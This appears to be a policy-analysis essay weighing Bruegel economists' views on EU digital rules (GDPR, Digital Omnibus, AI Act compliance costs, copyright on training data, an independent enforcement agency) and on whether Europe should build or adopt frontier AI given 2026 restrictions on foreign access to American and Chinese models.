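Martens puts more weight on the economic value that the rules prevent from being created. In his Bruegel analysis of 8 December 2025, he cites research showing that the GDPR reduced investment in digital services, concentrated user data in the largest companies and raised prices for consumers. He welcomes the Digital Omnibus plan to let browsers answer cookie requests automatically, but criticises the exemption for media websites, which could keep collecting advertising data. He mainly objects that the Omnibus leaves the EU without a consistent principle for who may use data.

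EU rules on data sharing are inconsistent between health and farming. The European Health Data Space obliges medical providers to share data free of charge. Providers produce this data anyway while treating patients, so they need no extra payment to create it, and researchers can reuse it widely. Plans for a European farm data space would instead let farmers set the price and conditions for sharing their data. These plans also contradict the Data Act, which gives that control to the makers of farm machines.

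In Mariniello's terms, the health rules favour efficiency, while the farm plans are mostly about distribution. Martens is right that exclusive control discourages reuse, but a farmer may reasonably want some say over her harvest data if a machinery company can use it to sell her more expensive services. Free sharing would be easier to justify with limits on such uses, much as sharing health data requires protection for patients.

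Martens would give AI developers a general "sandbox" in which they could build and deploy models without immediately meeting every rule. He expects bad models to fail in the market before regulators can act. Mariniello partly agrees, and doubts that the AI Act needs to require accuracy when developers already compete on it. But buyers can only react to faults they notice. An employer may be satisfied with a hiring tool that wrongly rejects good applicants, because the employer never sees how they would have performed.

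*EU Digital Omnibus*, by the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, supports Martens's view that the reform tidies procedures and leaves most of the substance in place. Martens expected the omnibus to take at least a year to pass, but the AI part took about eight months.

### Copyright and training data

Martens would go further on copyright. A 2019 EU directive lets developers train models on works they can lawfully access unless the owner opts out, and more and more owners do. In *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), Martens argues that licences cannot replace the missing data because of the transaction costs of finding, negotiating with and paying owners. If a small website's text is worth €5 to a developer and the contract costs €50, the developer won't sign one. A collecting society could negotiate for many owners at once, but it would still have to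 value each work. Developers may leave small publishers out, which would make models worse in languages that already have little text.

Martens bases his solution on patents. Anyone may study a published patent and build on its ideas, but only the holder may sell the invention. He would likewise let AI models learn from all lawfully accessible material, and apply copyright to what they produce.

Rights holders reply that this would leave too little reward for new work. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, argues in *Copyright & AI* (2026) that creators produce less when they expect AI companies to use their work without paying, citing a study for the European Parliament. AI companies would then lose too, because they need a continuing supply of good material. Christian Peukert of the University of Lausanne wrote the study, *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), according to PYMNTS.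 Martens also cites Peukert's research, but to support the claim that countries with looser copyright rules do better in AI.

Peukert recommends a compulsory licence, under which developers may use any work and a regulator sets the royalty. This would avoid the individual negotiations that worry Martens and still pay creators, so it is a better response to his argument than defending opt-outs. Someone would still have to divide the royalties among millions of owners. ITIF, a Washington think tank, opposes broad mandatory licensing in its comments to the Commission on copyright and, like Martens, wants the law to focus on harmful outputs.

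The sums are uncertain. Preiss (2026), in *Tech group warns EU copyright overhaul could put €600bn in AI value at risk*, reported an annual estimate from an industry-commissioned study. Martens argues that newer models rely more on synthetic data and less on copyrighted works, which is a reason for caution about such figures.

### What compliance costs

For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas asked companies of different sizes and sectors, along with civil society groups, about the AI Act. They conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. Such a sample can show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are. The German AI Association, whose board includes Kilian, supported the study. Kilian also runs an AI testing company.

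Most participants supported the Act's aims. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90 percent of the Act's conformity assessment overlapped with checks it already performed under German banking rules. Removing this duplication should barely reduce protection for the public. Small companies were unsure whether the GDPR let them use the sensitive data they needed to look for bias, which the Act requires them to do. Some companies avoided high-risk products, and others postponed compliance because no authority was yet checking. Civil society participants replied that companies had helped cause the delays they complained about.

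In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) expected compliance through technical standards to cost smaller companies about €200,000 a year or more, which could decide whether a start-up with ten employees survives. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE estimated the AI Act's cost to the whole economy at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is roughly 0.02 percent of EU output and one-eighteenth of the group's estimate for cybersecurity rules. Even if the industry's figure is right, direct compliance spending on the AI Act is too small to explain much of Europe's technology gap.

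Delays may be more expensive. TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August* cites an industry survey from February 2026 in which 58 percent of EU and UK developers reported that regulation had delayed launches. They said legal uncertainty cost firms an average of €94,000 to €322,000 each. These are the companies' own estimates, and they cover more than the AI Act.

Compliance costs and legal uncertainty need different remedies. A company bears compliance costs even when it knows exactly what to do, as N26 does when it documents the same risk twice. Uncertainty leads companies to wait, hire lawyers or withhold products because nobody can tell them what the law requires. Martens gives the clearest example of this. Europe's 27 national data protection authorities disagreed about whether developers could train on public social media posts, and several advanced models reached the EU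 nearly a year late. He blames the divided authority rather than the cost of complying, and a single early answer, even a strict one, would have ended the wait.

Postponing a rule saves compliance costs for a while but can prolong legal uncertainty. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) says that poor coordination between regulators makes companies less willing to introduce new products. In a European Investment Bank survey that Mariniello cites, 44 percent of companies called uncertainty a major obstacle to investment and 32 percent named regulation. The survey covered more than legal uncertainty, so these figures cannot show whether compliance or legal uncertainty costs companies more.

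Economists have had more time to measure the effects of the GDPR than those of the AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. One study cited in Mariniello's brief found that requiring consent for online tracking left a large travel intermediary with 12.5 percent fewer consumers, although the data of those who consented became more valuable. Another found that markets for web technology became more concentrated after the GDPR, perhaps because large companies can spread fixed compliance costs over more sales. These findings show that privacy rules can be costly, but not how much of the cost comes from bad design and how much from protection that legislators deliberately chose.

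### An independent enforcer

Companies also need to know that the authority applying the rules will not change course under political pressure. In *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), Mariniello argues that the Commission is poorly suited to enforce them because it also conducts trade and industrial policy. The Commission suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 under American pressure, and in late 2025 the United States demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. Such pressure, or pressure from Europeans who want the Commission to punish foreign competitors, could distort its decisions.

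Mariniello uses a simple game to explain how an independent agency might help. Enforcing a rule against an American company brings the EU a benefit, B. If the United States retaliates with tariffs, the EU suffers a larger loss, D. Once the threat is credible, enforcement leaves the EU with B − D, which is negative, while backing down leaves it with zero, so the Commission backs down. Politicians could not order an independent agency to do the same. Tariffs would then hurt the United States without changing the decision, and Mariniello expects Washington to give them up eventually. The argument depends on that expectation, because if the United States kept retaliating at its own expense, the EU would be worse off than with a Commission that could back down.

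Evidence from other fields gives the idea moderate support. A study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries linked formal independence to better perceived quality, but other research found that the benefit disappears when governments keep control in practice. Mariniello concedes that there is no evidence so far that the Commission has enforced its digital laws wrongly. The Commission has made few decisions, and it is hard to prove that it should have opened a case when it did not.

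He recommends an agency only for the Digital Services Act, which attracts the most political pressure because it affects online speech. The agency would supervise the largest platforms and search engines, demand information, inspect and audit them, decide whether they had broken the law, and impose fines and remedies. The Commission would still designate the platforms and could have the final word on broad principles. It would also keep enforcing the Digital Markets Act, because that law overlaps with competition law. The Commission would keep its share of AI Act enforcement, at least for now, because the rules are changing quickly and the people who draft them need the enforcers' expertise. The AI Act requires a review in 2029 of whether an EU agency is needed.

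The main legal obstacle to a digital agency is the Meroni doctrine, which comes from a 1958 court judgment and limits how much discretion the Commission can delegate. The EU's highest court relaxed it in 2014, allowing agencies some discretion under clear criteria and judicial review. Mariniello's model is the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which already has the power to supervise and fine companies directly. He estimates that a digital agency would need 200 to 250 staff for 21 platforms and search engines, and would take three to four years to set up.

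National governments may be harder to persuade than the courts. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports a separate proposal to start with a temporary cooperation forum, then create an agency, and make it fully independent only after a treaty change. The proposal is designed to overcome resistance from Brussels and national governments to losing powers and paying for a new body.

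Mariniello's narrower plan would also divide responsibility for AI on large platforms. In January 2026, users of X flooded the site with sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok. X had not mentioned this danger in its August 2025 risk assessment. The new agency would judge that assessment under the Digital Services Act, while the AI Office would supervise Grok under the AI Act as amended in July. X could receive conflicting instructions about the same fault unless the two bodies were required to coordinate.

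## Whether Europe should build frontier AI or adopt it

Martens and Mariniello disagree about digital rules, but both have argued that Europe would gain more from using AI than from building frontier models. Other work at Bruegel calls for more European computing capacity, because a foreign government can cut off the models that Europe adopts. Martens has recently co-written some of that work, so Bruegel's scholars are less divided over whether to build or adopt than they were in 2024.

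### Martens: growth below the frontier

In 2024 the EU was planning to turn EuroHPC, its network of scientific supercomputers, into "AI factories" where start-ups could train large models. Martens (2024), in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, objected that these were the wrong machines. Scientific simulation needs very precise arithmetic, while training an AI model needs enormous numbers of less precise calculations, run on many thousands of graphics chips that constantly exchange data. He put EuroHPC's stock of Nvidia chips at a few thousand, although its Leonardo supercomputer in Italy alone had nearly 14,000. Both figures were far below the 600,000 he reported for Meta.

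At more than $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, over twice EuroHPC's €7 billion budget for 2021 to 2027. Martens multiplied this by nine, for the nine supercomputers, and assumed the chips would be obsolete within a year, arriving at $162 billion a year. That overstates what Europe would need, because Meta's figure of 600,000 was the equivalent of its entire fleet, not of one centre, and Europe would not have to match that fleet nine times over. His point about rising costs is stronger. The cost of training leading models had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2016. If that continued, a single model would cost $60 billion to train by 2030, and the infrastructure behind it up to $500 billion.

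Europe's budget has grown since then. CEPS (2025) counts €10 billion for AI factories and another €20 billion, about a third of it public, for larger centres called gigafactories. The Commission invited bids in summer 2026 and expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). At that price, €20 billion would pay for five at most. The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, a €200 billion plan that The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* describes as behind schedule and small compared with American companies' spending. Grimm calculates in *Compute für alle* that the gigafactories would be 50 times smaller than the centres planned abroad.

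Even with enough computers, a European developer would lack customers. Microsoft can sell AI in its business software, Meta can use it in advertising and Google in search, so each spreads the cost of training over a global business. A European start-up has no comparable business at home through which to sell its AI, and too little private capital to wait for one, so it usually turns to an American partner. Public money can replace some of the capital but not the customers. Open Future calls the public support for gigafactories guaranteed demand, but that demand is for computing time, not for the models that developers train there. In October 2026, Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* still considered it unlikely that any country beyond the United States and China would win a significant market share with its own frontier developer.

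Martens therefore wanted Europe to specialise in derived models, which developers make by adapting an existing model to a particular task. A machine-tool maker, for example, could use its repair records to adapt a model for diagnosing faults. Adapting a model takes far less computing power than training a new one, and many suitable models are free to download. He saw no need for subsidies, since developers worldwide were already releasing more than a dozen derived models an hour. He asked instead for clear guidance on the AI Act, more venture capital and fewer obstacles to partnerships with large technology companies.

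### Mariniello: rules and use

Mariniello reaches a similar conclusion from competition policy. In Bruegel's *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (February 2026), he argues that a developer's nationality matters less than the rules it obeys. A European company can also build a biased model or take on work that conflicts with European standards. His example is the French consultancy Capgemini's contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. He would enforce the AI Act evenly rather than protect European champions, because companies follow the law when breaking it costs too much.

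He opposes "buy European" rules and looser merger control, because both would weaken competition without making anyone safer. By adopting them, Europe would also give up its principles for a model its rivals promote. He compares AI with electricity and telecommunications, where regulated access to the network let many other industries grow.

Mariniello expects the largest gains from integrating AI into industrial production, with small models that companies tune to their own data. Adoption has plenty of room to grow, since only 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in Eurostat's 2025 survey, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. But this approach depends on turning adoption into higher productivity, and he concedes that the United States has not yet worked out how to do that.

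Adopters would also have to share any gains with developers. In a rough 2024 calculation, Martens assumed that AI would raise productivity by 3 percent outside the digital sector, and that the digital firms investing in it would capture half the benefit. If all those firms were American, much of Europe's gain would go abroad. Competition between models would reduce the firms' share if customers could switch easily.

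### Whether a frontier lead lasts

Mariniello thinks the race is not worth winning because nobody stays ahead for long. Computing becomes more efficient, so the same performance costs less each year. Rivals can also copy a leading model by distillation, training another model on its outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly did this with OpenAI's models before its success in early 2025. *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (Martens, 2025) treats DeepSeek's cheap model as a sign that innovation would cost less and that developers could pool far more knowledge.

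The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The two-month Chinese lag that Mariniello cites supports his argument. But ICLE's *Build AI, Don't Block Access* stated in May that the gap between frontier systems and the next best was widening. ICLE is an American law and economics centre that opposes restrictions on foreign AI. A two-month lag and a widening gap can both be real, because the same lag means a larger difference in capability when models improve faster.

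The gap also matters more for some tasks than for others. In *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz says he runs a legal research system on small versions of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, but still uses frontier models for programming and for testing the small ones. In another arrangement, a frontier model delegates tasks to cheaper models and checks their results. This is one scholar's experience, but it suggests that companies can move much routine work to cheaper models but still need the best ones for the hardest tasks.

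Distillation is also an unreliable basis for a European strategy, because it requires access to the leading model's outputs. Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer keeps for internal use, and they have more difficulty with one that a government closes to foreigners. A follower also needs skilled engineers and considerable computing power. Short leads are therefore a good reason not to spend heavily on being first, but Europe still needs the capacity to follow.

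### Whether Europe can count on access

Martens accepted in 2024 that adoption would leave Europe partly dependent on American developers, but he thought both sides had too much to lose from splitting the market. By his estimate, developers that invested €1 trillion a year in AI models would need to sell to economies worth about €72 trillion to break even, roughly the combined size of the EU, the United States and the other advanced economies. However, the estimate counts only one year of benefits. If each year's productivity gain lasted four years, an economy of about €18 trillion, roughly the size of the EU's, would be enough. Martens wrote that if the market did split, the EU would have to subsidise its own infrastructure to become independent.

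On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited possible ways around the models' safeguards, according to APCO's *AI Access as a Geopolitical Risk* (2026). *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) reports that Anthropic had ninety minutes' notice. Anthropic could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* notes that the suspension was brief.

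The order exposes a weakness in Mariniello's argument about nationality. European law can regulate how an American company behaves in Europe, but it cannot make the company keep serving Europe if the US government forbids it. Mariniello does allow for disruption, and would have Europe invest in enough computing and cloud capacity to keep its economy viable.

The withdrawal's short duration is only partly reassuring, because it also affected American customers, which probably made it hard to maintain. If developers learn to verify customers' nationality, a later order could spare Americans and last longer. The US government may also gain other ways to restrict access. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to American technology,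 including rented computing power. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, suggested inviting Anthropic to establish itself in the EU, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. That would help little while the company remained subject to American orders.

Chinese models are the obvious alternative, but access to them is also uncertain. The Decoder reported that Chinese authorities had discussed limits on foreign use with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West's access* (2026) describes one option under which foreigners could keep using the online services but no longer download the models. This would remove the safer kind of access, since a company can keep running a downloaded model on its own machines even if the online service stops overnight. The Chinese companies warned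 that strict limits would slow their own development, which gives Beijing a reason not to impose them.

Bruegel economist Alicia García-Herrero and Martens responded on 19 October in a First Glance article, *What lessons should Europe take from China's tightening grip on its advanced AI?* They suggest that Europe could learn from the Chinese limits that it needs to do more to develop its own models. The emphasis differs from that of Martens's 2024 brief, but the reasoning is compatible. He had already accepted that a divided market would change the calculation about whether to build or adopt models, and by October 2026 the two main suppliers had restricted access or were considering it.

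The protection that Europe gets from each option depends on what a foreign government does.

| Event | Foreign model used online | Downloaded model on European machines | European frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington bars foreigners from an American model | Access to that model ends | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| Beijing ends downloads of Chinese models | Keeps working | Current version keeps working, without new ones | Keeps working |
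| Washington restricts chip exports | Little immediate effect | Keeps working, but is hard to expand | Keeps working, but its successor comes later |

During a short interruption, a downloaded model protects its users almost as well as a European frontier model would, and it costs far less. It becomes a worse substitute the longer the interruption lasts, because foreign models keep improving.

Some critics think even adoption concedes too much. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, calls it dangerous to suggest that Europe can thrive by building American frontier models into its factories. She objects above all to how much Europe would give in return for access, including energy and permitting incentives for the largest American cloud companies. Her objection is most persuasive as advice on bargaining, because a manufacturer that can switch to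 another model has less reason to accept bad terms, even if that model isn't European.

### Sharing computers and rules

García-Herrero and her co-author Soumitra Dutta, founder of the Portulans Institute in Washington, propose a cheaper protection than full independence. They describe an "N-2 problem" in which only two of the world's N states, the United States and China, can hope to control the whole chain from minerals and chips to models, and all the others depend on one or both. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* also finds that controlling the whole chain is infeasible for almost every country.

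Rules alone do not solve this, because regulation cannot restore a model that a supplier has withdrawn. García-Herrero and Dutta therefore propose combining rules with a small amount of shared computing power, enough to keep essential services running when a supplier withdraws. They call this "programmable sovereignty" and compare the shared computers to a spare wheel. States would still depend on suppliers in normal times, but they could negotiate without facing immediate collapse.

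The rules would work partly through software and contracts. A government could build requirements such as audit trails into the systems it buys. It could also specify which models may process medical or tax records, and where that work goes if a supplier fails. Participating states would test models independently, track the risks that build up when organisations deploy AI faster than they can check it, and agree on terms for exchanging data. Together, these states would be a large enough market to make global providers accept the conditions.

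García-Herrero and Dutta rate seven economies to show what each could contribute to a coalition. The EU gets the top rating for five of seven governance tools, but one of the two lowest ratings for nine of eleven layers of AI production. It leads only in chip-making equipment, almost entirely because of the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan has world-leading chip factories but weak governance tools. A coalition could combine EU rules and Taiwanese chips with South Korean memory, Japanese experience of data agreements and Indian digital infrastructure. The model is Airbus, for which European countries built different parts of an aircraft. Bruegel's podcast *The battle for the AI stack* discusses a smaller "Airbus for AI" among EU member states.

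García-Herrero and Dutta admit that Airbus was an unusually successful case. They also leave open why a country would keep sharing its computers once it had enough for itself. A crisis would make sharing harder, because several members might need the same machines at once. As a partial remedy, they propose that members agree on binding rules and common measurements before building anything.

Shared computers would also need a model to run. When Europeans lost access to Anthropic's models in June, more chips would not have restored it. The coalition would have to keep downloaded models ready and test them in advance for each essential service. Many of these services could probably manage for a while with a model some months behind the frontier.

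The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026 takes a different approach and would steer sensitive public-sector work away from providers tied to non-EU countries. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* objects that this could deprive public services of the best AI where it matters most. Mariniello's case against "buy European" rules supports the same objection. But a tax office has a security reason to avoid a supplier that a foreign government can order to cut off service, even if that supplier is better. The office could keep the better supplier if it also had a tested fallback, so a rule requiring fallbacks would address the risk with less harm to competition than a preference for European ownership.

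### Permits, electricity and the 15 percent target

A Bruegel policy brief of 10 September 2026 argues that capital alone will not close Europe's compute gap, and that the EU also needs faster permits, better grid access and "output-side sovereignty tools". Such tools would target what AI systems deliver rather than who owns the hardware. The routing and testing rules in García-Herrero and Dutta's paper are plausible examples.

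Grid access deserves priority because waiting for a connection costs data centres more than electricity does. ECFR's *Tomorrow’s market today* calculates that a megawatt-hour cost about $95 on European wholesale markets in 2025, and that the newest AI chips would earn around $8,540 from using it, at Amazon's rental prices. The comparison excludes the cost of the chips and buildings, but it shows why developers would accept European power prices if they could get a connection. *The AI race is shifting to power* (Yu, 2026) reports that getting one can take up to a decade in some European markets. Developers are already moving to places with spare capacity. The average European site planned for 2026 to 2028 is 175 kilometres from a major city, compared with 46 kilometres for projects completed from 2022 to 2025, according to Reuters data in Social Europe's *Europe’s AI revolution runs on public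 infrastructure*.

Faster grid connections for data centres can mean slower ones for housing or for factories that want to replace gas with electricity, so governments have to weigh AI capacity against these other uses. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) sets an ambitious target: Europe should have 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Its backers include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, according to Stanciuc (2026), who reports the target in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. In November 2025 the EU had about 5 percent, the United States 75 percent and China 15 percent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Europe would have to triple its share while the total grows, so if world capacity grew tenfold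 by 2030, Europe's would have to grow thirtyfold.

The strategy goes much further than a spare wheel, but it conflicts with the case for adoption less than it first appears to. Companies that use AI also need computers to run it, so extra capacity would serve them even if Europe never trained a frontier model. However, the strategy leaves out how best to support adoption, so it cannot show that spending on data centres would achieve more than spending on helping companies use AI.

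The coalition's timetable is the hardest part to meet, since it gives Europe only a year to act. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported a similar warning from an EU envoy at the end of November. A data centre that still needs a grid connection is unlikely to open that soon in much of Europe, but a public service can install and test a downloaded model on existing machines now.
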